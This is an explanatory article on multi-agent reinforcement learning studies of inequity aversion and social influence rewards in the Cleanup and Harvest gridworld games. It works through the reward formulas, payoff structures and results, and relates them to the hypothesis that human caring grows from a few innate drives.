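# Inequity aversion and social influence rewards in sequential social dilemmas, and what they show about simple drives and caring

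## The question about simple drives and the two games used to study it

Inequity aversion and social influence are two artificial rewards that researchers have given to groups of learning programs, called agents, to see whether they would cooperate. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, penalised agents for having more or less than the others. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for actions that changed what another agent did next. Most of these researchers worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Jaques was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Both teams used the games Cleanup and Harvest, in which five agents collect apples on a grid. The group does badly if each agent learns only from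 the apples it collects itself, and groups did better with the extra rewards.

The results bear on where people's caring for others comes from. One answer, the simple-drives hypothesis, is that genes supply a small set of innate reward signals, from which a person raised among other people develops compassion, guilt and a sense of fairness through general-purpose learning over a lifetime. Steve Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has developed a detailed theory along these lines. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum and starts out with randomly initialised learning algorithms, and a Steering Subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose logic the genes specify. In his account, the social instincts are in the Steering Subsystem, and compassion, friendship and spite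 all develop from them.

The hypothesis combines a claim about learning with a claim about drives, and either could be wrong on its own. The idea that the neocortex runs more or less one algorithm throughout, which Byrnes discusses in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, supports the claim about learning. Differences between regions would then resemble different settings of the same program. The claim about drives requires the list of innate drives to be short, but a brain could run on innate drives plus learning and still have hundreds of drives. Even sympathetic writers leave room for doubt that the list is short. Byrnes, in *Social drives 1*, describes innate drives as circuits that are hard to put into words and need not match any familiar concept. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* proposes a brain with many highly specific cost functions, each suited to the animal's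 way of life.

The length of the list matters to anyone who wants to build a machine that cares about people. If caring grows from a few reward signals, engineers could in principle write them down and train a machine on them. Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* proposes something close to this. It suggests improving on the brain's mechanisms of empathy, altruism and love, and testing the results in closed simulations. Those who stress the complexity of human values maintain that caring rests on a long list of evolutionary accidents. If they are right, the list would be harder to write down, and a machine with only part of it might behave in ways no human would.

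Groups of artificial agents seem well suited to testing the hypothesis because an experimenter can keep the learning algorithm fixed and change only the drive. If adding one term to the reward makes a group of selfish learners keep a river clean, then at least one social behaviour comes from a drive simple enough to write as a one-line formula. Showing that the agents care would take further argument, since cooperation is a pattern in what agents do, and the games record only apples, fines and waste.

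### Reinforcement learning and the baseline agent

Reinforcement learning is trial-and-error learning from a numerical signal, the reward. At each step an agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is often zero. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions, and the agent learns by adjusting this policy to increase the sum of its future rewards. Later rewards count for less in that sum, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, which Jaques and colleagues set at 0.99. At that rate an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now, and an apple 500 steps away is worth less than 0.01. An agent that ruins its food supply for the second half of a long game therefore loses almost no discounted reward.

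Extrinsic reward comes from the game itself, and intrinsic reward is whatever the designers add. In psychology, the term "intrinsic" covers things people do without outside reinforcement. *Value Internalization* (2024) lists play, exploration and the warm glow of altruism as examples, and suggests that natural selection has probably shaped both kinds of reward. The agents' learning algorithm receives only a weighted sum of the two, with nothing to indicate which part came from an apple and which from a designer's formula. In Byrnes's picture of the brain, both would belong in the Steering Subsystem, with the apple reward playing the role of hunger and the added reward that of a social instinct.

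Both teams trained their agents with an algorithm called asynchronous advantage actor-critic, or A3C. It uses a neural network with two outputs. The actor is the policy. The critic is an estimate, V, of how much discounted reward will follow from the present situation. After the agent has played a few more steps, say k of them, the algorithm works out a quantity known as the advantage:

advantage = (discounted rewards over the k steps) + γᵏ × V(situation after k steps) − V(situation at the start)

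where γ is the discount factor. If the advantage is positive, things went better than the critic's estimate, and the algorithm makes the action that led there more probable. If it is negative, the action becomes less probable. "Asynchronous" refers to the parallel copies that speed up the process; Hughes and colleagues ran 24 copies of each agent in separate instances of the game.

The baseline agent in these experiments is an A3C learner trained only on the extrinsic reward. The five agents do not share networks or pool their experience, so for each agent the other four are part of the environment. This makes learning harder, because the other agents' behaviour changes as they learn.

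### Sequential social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, cooperation by everyone gives a better result than defection by everyone, yet individuals have a reason to defect. Textbooks present it as a matrix game, in which two players each choose once between the two options. Four payoffs describe the game: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, S for the "sucker" who cooperates with a defector, and T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count such a game as a social dilemma if it meets the following conditions:

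- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
- 2R > T + S, so steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

Three standard games, with the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use, show how greed and fear come apart.

| Game | R | P | S | T | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
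| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Fear |

Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma in the same 2017 work. They objected that matrix games treat cooperation as a single choice, whereas people outside the laboratory cooperate over time and to varying degrees, while watching what others do and seeing only part of the situation. They therefore kept the inequalities and applied them to Markov games, in which everyone's actions, together with chance, determine the next state of a shared world. The experimenter sorts some policies into a cooperative set and others into a defecting set, lets them play one another, and enters the long-run payoffs as R, P, S and T. If the inequalities hold, the game is a sequential social dilemma. The sorting involves some judgement, since policies differ by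 degree and the experimenter has to pick a threshold on a measured behaviour such as aggressiveness.

The extra structure changes the predictions. Leibo and colleagues tabulated the payoffs for the first two games of this type, a fruit-gathering game and a wolf-pack hunt, and found that both reduced to a Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet the same change in conditions encouraged cooperation in one game and discouraged it in the other. A theorist who had only the two payoff matrices would have expected it to have the same effect in both.

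With five players the payoff matrix becomes a five-dimensional table, so Hughes and colleagues restated the definition using a Schelling diagram, which plots two curves. Take one player and suppose that ℓ of the others cooperate. Let C(ℓ) be the player's payoff from cooperating and D(ℓ) the payoff from defecting. (The published notation sometimes counts the player among the cooperators and sometimes does not; here ℓ always means the others.) For N players, the game is a dilemma if:

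- C(N−1) > D(0): universal cooperation beats universal defection.
- C(N−1) > C(0): universal cooperation beats being the only cooperator.
- D(ℓ) > C(ℓ) when ℓ is small (fear), or when ℓ is large (greed), or both.

All of this is visible at a glance. The right-hand end of the cooperation curve has to stand higher than the left-hand end of either curve, and the defection curve has to run above the cooperation curve at one end at least. The two-player Prisoner's Dilemma in the table gives a cooperation line from 0 up to 3 and a defection line from 1 up to 4. Defecting always pays one point more, whatever the other player does, but two players who both follow that advice get 1 each when they could have had 3. (The condition about taking turns drops out of the version for many players.)

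These curves can't be worked out by hand for Cleanup or Harvest, so Hughes and colleagues got them by training agents under altered rules. In Harvest, they made some agents cooperate by blocking them from picking apples where apples were sparse. In Cleanup, they made some agents free-riders by removing their ability to clean, and gave the others a small share of the group's reward to encourage them to clean. Both games passed the test. The curves depend on the policies these agents learned, so other ways of cooperating or defecting would produce somewhat different ones, but the general shape follows from the games' rules.

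Cleanup and Harvest are also intertemporal dilemmas, meaning that over a short enough horizon the best policy is always to defect. Defection brings an immediate benefit, but the damage comes later. This delay adds a second difficulty to the conflict of interest for an algorithm that discounts the future and has to discover every link between action and consequence by trial and error. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, propose grading the severity of such games by the least amount of reward that players would have to exchange to align individual and collective interests.

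### Cleanup

Cleanup is a public goods game, in which someone has to give something up to provide what everybody uses. The map has an orchard on one side and a river on the other. *Should I tear down this wall?* (Kramár, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2020) uses the game to study interventions in groups, and gives the map's size as 18 by 25 cells and the length of an episode as 1,000 steps. Each of the five agents sees a 15 by 15 window around itself, so an agent on the far side of the river cannot see whether apples have appeared in the orchard. Agents can move, turn, fire a cleaning beam that removes waste, and fire a fining beam at one another. An apple gives a reward of 1, and cleaning gives none. A fine takes 1 from the user and 50 from the target, and a shot that misses takes nothing.

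New waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40% of the river, and at that level no apples grow. Each episode begins with the river already saturated, so the agents have no apples to eat unless some of them clean it.

The exact growth rule needs some care, because the printed formula seems to run backwards. The supplement by Hughes and colleagues puts the probability of a new apple at 0.125x "for a given saturation x of the river". If x is the share of the river under waste, a dirtier river grows more apples, which contradicts the main text, where waste lowers growth in a straight line until it stops. The open code for the games, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, resolves the conflict. Eugene Vinitsky and Natasha Jaques first developed it, and Hughes, Leibo and a third member of the original team helped them reproduce the games. Radke, Larson and Brecht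 (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, ran the code with its default settings and report a growth probability of 5% per step at each orchard location when the river is clean, falling linearly to zero when waste covers 40%. With w for the share of the river under waste, that is

p = 0.125 × (0.4 − w) when w is below 0.4, and p = 0 otherwise.

The slope of this line is 0.05 divided by 0.4, or 0.125, which matches the factor in the printed formula. So x almost certainly stands for the distance below saturation, and the error is in the wording. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) gives a general form of the rule whose value also falls as pollution rises, and *Clean Up*, the documentation of a later seven-player version, lists the same 0.05 and 0.4 as defaults.

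Under the corrected formula, each empty orchard cell has a 2.5% chance per step of growing an apple when waste covers 20% of the river. Removing a little more waste raises that chance equally in every cell, which benefits whoever is in the orchard. That is seldom the cleaner, who is at the river. The temptation to defect comes more from greed than from fear. If no one else cleans, an agent that stays in the orchard gets no apples, so it has none to lose by going to clean. Defection becomes attractive only once another agent has started cleaning.

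### Harvest

Harvest is a commons game, in which agents have nothing to provide but share a stock that everyone can deplete. It is based on a game that Perolat, Leibo and colleagues presented in 2017 in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Agents in that game could knock one another out of play for 25 steps. Hughes and colleagues replaced the knock-out with the same fine as in Cleanup. Like Cleanup, Harvest has five agents, a 15 by 15 view and a reward of 1 per apple. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the map resets.

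Apples grow back only near other apples. In each empty cell where an apple can grow, the chance of regrowth per time step depends on how many apples are within two cells, measured along rows and columns. The chance is 0 with no apples in that range, 0.005 with one, 0.02 with two, and 0.05 with three or more.

In a two-by-two block of four apples with no others nearby, picking one leaves three neighbours, and the empty cell takes about 20 steps on average to refill. If an agent picks a second apple before then, each empty cell has two neighbouring apples and takes about 50 steps. With three gone, each takes about 200 steps, a fifth of the episode. Once the fourth is picked, nothing grows there again until the reset. The fourth apple gives the same reward as the first. An agent that leaves it has no assurance that the next agent will do the same, so fear of losing the apple to a greedy neighbour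 probably adds to greed as a reason to pick it.

Cleanup requires players to contribute, while Harvest requires them to hold back, so a reward that produces one behavior may not produce the other. Researchers still use both games. The benchmark suite *SocialJax* (2025) includes versions of them, and *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) uses Harvest to study reputation. The number of players and the effect of the beam vary between versions, so it is risky to compare raw scores across publications.

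### Measuring cooperation, and what the measures miss

An individual agent's reward shows little about how the group is doing, so researchers measure collective return, the total extrinsic reward of all agents in an episode. (Perolat and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues divide it by the number of steps, which changes the scale but not the ranking of groups.) The total includes fines as well as apples. Each successful fine removes 51 points, so a group can keep its orchard in excellent condition and still have a low total.

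Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, the economists' usual index of inequality. If agent i has return Rᵢ,

E = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all i and j) / (2N × sum of all returns).

E is 1 when all agents earn the same amount. If k of the five agents earn nothing and the others share equally, E is 1 − k/5, so a group in which one agent earns nothing still scores 0.8. Heavy fining can make an agent's return negative, and E may then fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. It is near 500 if they collect steadily through a 1,000-step episode, and about 100 if they strip the map evenly over the first 200 steps. For Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues also measure how much waste the agents remove.

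Each of these measures can make a group look better than it is when read alone. Five agents that destroy the orchard while taking equal shares of the apples have perfect equality, and an agent that finds a single apple at step 900 has very high sustainability. Collective return deserves the most suspicion because it is the usual measure of cooperation and the one used to report the main results.

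In some of Jaques and colleagues' Harvest training runs, one agent never learned to eat apples. The group's collective return rose because four agents depleted the apples less than five would have, which made sustainable harvesting easier. The higher return could therefore be mistaken for cooperation. Jaques and colleagues discarded every Harvest run in which this happened, as Hughes and colleagues had done before them, and also reported a second score that multiplies collective return by equality. Both precautions are reasonable, but discarding runs means that the published Harvest curves describe a filtered set.

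Agents can also use force to reduce the number of agents harvesting apples. Perolat and colleagues tracked the measures during training in their version with the knock-out beam and saw three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents were clumsy and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at picking, and the apple supply collapsed. At the low point, they gathered less than half as many apples as when they moved at random, and none were left by around the middle of the episode. From about episode 1,500, the totals recovered, eventually to slightly above their starting level, and sustainability recovered too.

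The agents' shooting had changed. They had learned to tag rivals near scarce apples, and later near plentiful ones, which kept so many agents out of play that the apples had time to grow back. In a comparison without the beam, agents harvested much less sustainably. In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could tag, and it took over a small territory, harvested it carefully and out-earned the rest. Wu reasonably concludes that sustainability in this game comes from excluding competitors, not from voluntary restraint. The finding does not apply directly to the version with fines, where the target stays on the map, but it is a good reason to check how a group reached its total before crediting it with anything like consideration.

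The oddest case involves agents with the most generous reward of all. In a supplementary experiment, Jaques and colleagues trained agents on their own reward plus a multiple η of everyone else's:

reward for agent k = own reward + η × (sum of the other agents' rewards).

They tried values of η from 0 to 2, and 0.85 worked best in both Cleanup and Harvest. At that value, the learner gets nearly as much reward from an apple another agent eats as from one it eats itself. Totals rose in both games, but the apples were divided extremely unequally. In Cleanup, across all the settings they tried, every solution with a collective return above 20 left at least one agent without a positive return.

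The formula helps explain this, because a sum doesn't depend on who gets what. An agent that spends the whole episode at the river, eats nothing and keeps four others supplied receives 0.85 for each of their apples, so it does very well by the standard it trains on. Nothing in the reward encourages the others to relieve it. Hughes and colleagues left group-reward agents out of their comparisons for a different reason: rewarding agents for the group's total assumes the altruism that the research is supposed to explain. They also point out that agents collect reward for apples they had no part in producing, which interferes with their learning, especially in larger groups.

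Splitting all rewards equally among all agents may not produce the largest harvest. Radke and colleagues tested this with six agents in Cleanup. In most trials, two agents did most of the picking and four cleaned, which was more cleaning than the orchard needed. When the same six agents shared rewards only within teams of two or three, they usually settled on four pickers and two cleaners and earned more. The fully sharing group always had a perfect equality score of 1, no matter how few apples the cleaners picked, because Radke and colleagues calculated the score after the rewards were split.

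## How the inequity aversion reward is computed

The formula behind the inequity aversion reward comes from economics. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Fehr and Schmidt sought a single model to explain experimental results that seemed to contradict one another. In public goods experiments, each subject decides how much money to put into a pot that benefits everyone. Across the studies they collected, 73% of subjects put in nothing in the final round. When subjects in a similar experiment could also pay to punish one another, roughly 80% put in everything. Fehr and Schmidt proposed that some people are selfish while others dislike unequal outcomes, and they kept the usual assumption that everyone is rational.

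A player's utility in their model is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(N−1) × (sum over j of max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0)) − β/(N−1) × (sum over j of max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)).

Here N is the number of players, xᵢ is player i's own payoff, and j stands for each of the other players in turn. The expression max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) is the amount by which j is ahead of i, or zero if j is not ahead. The first sum is the disadvantageous inequity term, loosely called envy, and its weight is α. The second is the advantageous inequity term, loosely called guilt, and its weight is β. Dividing by N−1 turns both sums into averages, so inequality does not count for more relative to i's own payoff just because the group is larger.

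Suppose five players have payoffs of 12, 8, 6, 4 and 0, and each has α = 1 and β = 0.4.

| Player | Payoff | Average shortfall | Average lead | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 7.5 | 12 − 3 = 9 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 3.5 | 8 − 1 − 1.4 = 5.6 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 − 2 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| D | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 4 − 3.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 |
| E | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 − 7.5 = −7.5 |

C trails A by 6 and B by 2, and leads D by 2 and E by 6. If all five had 6, C's payoff would be unchanged, but its utility would rise from 3.2 to 6. If A instead gave 2 to B, C's utility would stay at 3.2, because A and B would still lead C by a total of 8. E's payoff of 0 lowers C's utility only because C has 6. Fehr and Schmidt call this kind of inequity aversion self-centred, meaning that players compare themselves with each of the others and ignore inequality among the others.

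With two players the formula reduces to a pair of weighted sums, which *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) writes out:

- When ahead: U = (1 − β) × own payoff + β × the other's payoff.
- When behind: U = (1 + α) × own payoff − α × the other's payoff.

So the same player benefits from the other's gains while ahead and from the other's losses while behind. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other. At β = 1, the player would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce the lead. Fehr and Schmidt thought this very implausible, so they required β to be below 1. They set no upper limit on α, but assumed it is at least as large as β because people generally mind being behind more than being ahead.

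### From one payoff to a stream of rewards

The utility function takes one payoff per player, but agents in Cleanup and Harvest earn rewards apple by apple over 1,000 steps. Applying the formula to each step's rewards fails badly. Suppose one agent eats an apple on every odd step and another on every even step. They earn the same amount, yet on every step one is ahead by 1 and the other behind by 1. If the second agent stopped eating altogether, it would still be behind by 1 on the odd steps, so its envy penalty would be the same even though it now earned nothing.

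Comparing the agents' total rewards at the end of the episode would solve that problem, but for most of the episode the penalty would be so far in the future that discounting would give it almost no weight.

Hughes and colleagues chose something in between. Each agent has a smoothed reward, e, which starts at zero in each episode and changes at every step:

e(t) = γ × λ × e(t−1) + r(t)

Here r(t) is the agent's extrinsic reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a further number between 0 and 1 that makes old rewards fade faster. The same arithmetic appears elsewhere in reinforcement learning in eligibility traces, which keep a fading record of recent events so that a later reward can still strengthen the behaviour that led to it. The agent's reward for learning, u, then compares the smoothed rewards at every step:

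uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) × (sum over j of max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0)) − β/(N−1) × (sum over j of max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0))

This u replaces the extrinsic reward in the advantage calculation, so the critic learns to predict future penalties along with future apples.

Hughes and colleagues printed the equation with an error in its last term, which subtracts eⱼ from eⱼ instead of from eᵢ. Read literally, the term would always be zero and β would have no effect. The intended meaning is clear because the state and action beside the first eⱼ are those of agent i. The version published at the NeurIPS conference has the same error. The form above is the corrected one in Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), *Fairness over Equality*. One derivation in the original supplement also swaps α and β, using α for the penalty on being ahead.

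The effect of smoothing on the two agents who eat on alternate steps can be illustrated with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.975. (Hughes and colleagues give no value for either, so these are only an illustration.) The product is about 0.965, so an apple's weight in the smoothed reward halves in about 20 steps. While the two agents eat equally, the second one's average shortfall is about 0.25. If it stops eating, its shortfall grows to an average of about 14.4, more than fifty times as much. Turn-taking still brings a small penalty, but the penalty now depends mainly on who has been getting the apples.

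Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) give the same reason for averaging rewards over time in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, a follow-up with some of the same researchers. They say a social preference should not depend on the exact steps on which different players receive their rewards. They also tried a forward-looking version, which replaces past rewards with each agent's estimate of the rewards it is about to receive.

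### How smoothing changes the weights

Smoothing also makes α and β much stronger than they look. If an agent earns d more than another on every step, the gap between their smoothed rewards is d on the first step, then d + γλd, and so on, approaching

d / (1 − γλ).

With the illustrative values, 1/(1 − γλ) is about 29. A steady lead of one apple per step therefore grows to a gap of about 29, and the penalty applies to the whole gap at every step.

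Hughes and colleagues tested different weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In a one-shot game, a β of 0.05 would do almost nothing. A player who pays a dollar into Fehr and Schmidt's common pot gets back a fraction a of it, plus relief from guilt worth at most β. If a + β is below 1, the player does best to contribute nothing, whatever the others do. In almost all the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, a was 0.5 or less, so β would have to be at least 0.5 to make contributing worthwhile. After smoothing, a β of 0.05 acts like 0.05 × 29, or about 1.4, so an agent that is ahead of everyone loses more through the penalty than it gains from its extra apples. If it starts level and keeps eating faster than the rest, the penalty overtakes the extra reward after 34 steps, well within the range that a discounting learner can take into account.

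All of this depends on the assumed λ. Demir and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, with β = 0.05 in their version of Harvest. Wang and colleagues used a single decay factor of 0.975 in place of the product γλ. They evolved their weights instead of fixing β, but the table includes their decay factor to show the effect a β of 0.05 would have with it. The last column gives the total penalty from one extra apple for an agent that stays ahead of all the others, with later penalties discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step.

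| Setting | γλ | Factor | β = 0.05 acts like | Discounted penalty per extra apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demir and colleagues | 0.891 | 9 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Illustration, λ = 0.975 | 0.965 | 29 | 1.44 | 1.13 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.975 | 40 | 2.00 | 1.44 |

An apple is worth 1, so a lone leader would still gain from eating more in the first row but would lose in the other two. With γ = 0.99, the steady leader's gains turn to losses at a λ of about 0.96, or about 0.97 with discounting. The published values don't show whether the original agents were above or below this threshold, so their guilt may have been a mild discouragement or strong enough to make a leader's extra apples worthless. It also makes little sense to compare their β of 0.05 with a β measured in people or in agents with a different λ.

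The same factor applies to envy, so an α of 5 acts like an α of about 144. For an agent behind all the others, the reward for an extra apple therefore comes mostly from a smaller envy penalty.

### Closing the gap by fining

The disadvantageous term depends only on the difference between two smoothed rewards. An agent that is behind can shrink that difference by earning more or by making the other agent earn less, and the second is often easier in these games.

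Take five agents in Harvest with α = 5 and β = 0. One rival has a smoothed reward of 20, and the other four agents, including the one deciding what to do, have 10 each. If our agent does nothing, its penalty on this step is 5/4 × 10 = 12.5. It has two ways to improve on that:

- If it eats an apple, it gets a reward of 1 and the gap falls to 9. Its total for the step is 1 − 11.25 = −10.25, an improvement of 2.25.
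- If it fines the rival, it pays 1 and the rival loses 50. The rival falls to −30 and no longer causes any envy. Our agent falls to 9 and now trails the three bystanders by 1 each, which costs 3.75. Its total is −1 − 3.75 = −4.75, an improvement of 7.75.

On this step, the fine adds more than three times as much reward as the apple. A fine of 10 would have been enough to bring the rival level, so most of the 50 is excess. An agent with β = 0 loses no reward for the excess, and one with β = 0.05 would lose only about 0.5 on that step.

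Fehr and Schmidt worked out when such spending makes sense. With two players, giving up a dollar is worthwhile if the other player loses at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is 1.20 when α is 5. With five players, someone who trails all the others needs the target to lose at least 4.80, because paying for the fine widens the gaps with the other three. The beam takes 50 for each unit spent, far more than either threshold. Their model also gives two conditions under which one envious player can keep a whole group contributing to a public good. That player must be willing to contribute if the others do, and the price of taking one unit from someone must be below α/((N−1)(1+α)). At the price in these games, 1/50, the second condition holds in a group of five for any α above about 0.09. Harvest is very different from their two-stage game, but an α of 5 is far above that minimum.

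In Fehr and Schmidt's game, the players who are ahead are the ones who contributed less, so envy is directed at free-riders. The formula doesn't guarantee this in a gridworld. For the same lead, an agent envies a rival that stripped a patch bare as much as one that found a distant patch and picked it carefully. It gains the same 7.75 from fining either one.

### Closing the gap by giving up apples

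An agent that is ahead has a similar choice. With α = 0 and β = 0.05, if one agent has a smoothed reward of 20 and the other four have 10 each, the leader's penalty is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 per step. Its average lead falls by 1, and its penalty by 0.05, if the other four each eat one more apple or if the leader skips an apple it would otherwise have eaten. Over the following steps, as the effect fades, either change reduces the leader's penalty by about 1.4 in total under the illustrative λ, provided that it stays ahead. Skipping the apple gives up a reward of 1, so the leader gains about 0.4 overall even if no one else benefits. Economists call this levelling down, since it reduces inequality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone.

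Cleaning the river combines both effects. The cleaner gives up apples while it is away from the orchard, and the others may eat more later. The first effect starts to reduce the cleaner's penalty as soon as it stops eating, so an agent could get this reduction by standing still. The second effect begins only after apples have grown and others have found them. With λ = 0.9, skipping an apple would reduce the penalty by less than half of the reward given up, so levelling down would leave the agent worse off.

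A whole group can get stuck this way. Suppose all five agents have smoothed rewards of zero and apples are available. The first to eat one gains 1 but then incurs about 1.4 in penalties (about 1.1 after discounting) if the others don't follow. No agent benefits from starting, though each would benefit from keeping pace if the others were eating. The group could therefore settle on eating together or on the perfectly equal outcome of eating nothing.

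Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, ran into this with a different learning algorithm. In their version of Cleanup, agents with a strong penalty on being ahead harvested nothing in any of the tuning runs, so tuning settled on a weak penalty. They suspect this happened partly because the smoothed reward counts only past rewards. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner too. They did not test this explanation directly, but they tried adding an estimate of future rewards to the comparison. This doubled the group's return in Cleanup for agents that could see the whole map and estimated one another's rewards. With the original game's 15 by 15 view, it lowered the return instead, and agents with access to the others' true rewards harvested nothing, compared with 573 apples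 without the addition.

### What the calculation needs as input

An agent computes its penalty at each step from its own reward, every other agent's reward and the running totals from earlier steps. It does not need to know what the others did, saw or intended. Mohamed and colleagues' comparison of methods lists rewards as the only information about other agents that inequity aversion uses during training. The calculation also assumes that an apple is worth the same to everyone and that all five agents are the right comparison group. Fehr and Schmidt considered the choice of comparison group an empirical question. Their model compares each player with all the others because laboratory subjects enter as equals and receive their roles at random.

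Hughes and colleagues supplied the rewards directly and let each agent observe everyone's smoothed reward at every step. An agent's penalty can therefore change as soon as another agent eats an apple out of its sight. Fehr and Schmidt's players needed less information, since anyone who knows the rules of a simple game can work out what each outcome pays the others. Demir and colleagues object that this constant access to everyone's rewards is hard to reconcile with Cleanup and Harvest, where agents are supposed to see only part of the map.

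## What inequity-averse agents learned to do

In *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas*, the earlier version of their study, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) expected guilt and envy to produce cooperation in different ways. Guilt would discourage defectors directly, because an agent that gets ahead by free-riding loses part of what it gains. Envy would work through the other agents, by giving cooperators that fall behind a reason to fine whoever is ahead, which makes free-riding less rewarding.

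Hughes and colleagues tested the two terms separately in groups of five agents playing Cleanup or Harvest, and varied how many of the five had the extra term. The guilt term helped in Cleanup and the envy term helped in Harvest, but neither had much effect in the other game. Hughes and colleagues present these results as learning curves. Jaques and colleagues later reported collective returns of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest for the inequity-averse agents.

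### Two cleaners in Cleanup

When all five agents had the guilt term, two of them started cleaning and kept doing it, and collective return rose above the baseline's. Two cleaners may well be enough for this map, because new waste appears on average once every two steps and a third cleaner might have had little left to remove.

Hughes and colleagues think guilt works here because it gives the agents a clear signal. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, which grows apples for the others to eat, and they expect agents to learn this quickly by trial and error. They call cleaning the fastest way to reduce the penalty, but this is doubtful because an agent can shrink its lead sooner by not eating.

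A later experiment with pairs of agents gives some support to this doubt. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) used a harder version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. Inequity-averse pairs reached an average equality of 0.60, compared with 0.34 for selfish pairs, but they cleaned no more often. In seven of the ten training runs, one agent did nearly all the cleaning. The free-rider narrowed the gap mostly by letting the cleaner have some of the apples. A pair trained with a different algorithm may not behave like a group of five, but the result shows that inequity aversion can lead agents to share the harvest more evenly without cleaning any more.

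Envy did not improve cooperation in Cleanup. An envious agent can fine a free-rider in the orchard, and the free-rider may learn to keep away, but that doesn't clean the river. Hughes and colleagues write that punishment may push agents to try new behaviour but doesn't make cleaning itself more attractive.

### One agent polices Harvest

In Harvest, an agent cooperates by leaving apples alone, so an agent that backs off to escape a fine is also cooperating. Envy helped much more than guilt in this game. A single envious agent in a group of five made the group's harvesting sustainable by fining agents that took too much.

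The other four agents had no intrinsic reward. They were ordinary selfish learners who could lose 50 points for overharvesting, so self-interest is enough to explain their restraint. The envious agent's reward for closing a gap is likewise enough to explain why it fined them. No agent in the group had a reward for keeping the orchard healthy.

The policing also used up a huge amount of reward in fines, which Hughes and colleagues found by comparing the number of apples eaten with the collective return. Each successful fine removes 51 points, so ten in an episode cancel out 510 apples. The group still finished above the baseline, but the orchard had improved much more than the collective return suggests. Hughes and colleagues compare this waste to that in laboratory experiments where people pay to punish one another.

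Giving all five agents the guilt term brought only a small improvement in collective return, apples eaten and sustainability. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to noise, because who is ahead at a given moment depends on the exact arrangement of apples near each agent, which changes quickly. Another, simpler reason may be that five greedy agents can take nearly all the apples while staying roughly level with one another, in which case the guilt term penalizes them little. In the two-player Harvest that Wei and colleagues ran, selfish agents had an equality score of 0.99 and left hardly any apples on the map. The guilt term also doesn't distinguish between apples. Taking the last apple in a patch adds 1 to an agent's lead, and so does taking an apple from a dense patch, where it would have grown back within a few steps.

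### Paying the penalty late

Both terms might help by making temporal credit assignment easier, which has little to do with fairness. Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a reward or a loss, and it is hard in Cleanup and Harvest because the harm from defection comes late. In *Inequity aversion improves credit assignment in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Hughes and colleagues (2018) make this delay central to their explanation of why inequity aversion helps.

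On this view, the inequity terms lead to a penalty soon after an agent defects. The defector usually gets ahead straight away, which triggers the guilt penalty. Envy works less directly. The other agents fall behind, one of them fires at the defector, and the fine arrives soon after the overharvesting.

To test this, Hughes and colleagues delayed the intrinsic reward, so the agents received the same kind of penalty some time after the inequality that caused it. They tested guilt in Cleanup, using the collective return as the measure. They tested envy in Harvest by counting the apples eaten, which leaves out the fines. In both games the delay removed the benefit.

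So a reward that disfavours inequality works only if the penalty arrives close in time to the behaviour that needs changing. An agent can learn to clean because cleaning tends to come shortly before its penalty shrinks, without representing the other agents' needs or even the connection between the river and the apples. Much of the effect therefore looks like that of a "shaping reward", the reinforcement learning term for a signal that guides a learner towards behaviour it would otherwise be slow to find. Hughes and colleagues describe punishment in Harvest in these terms.

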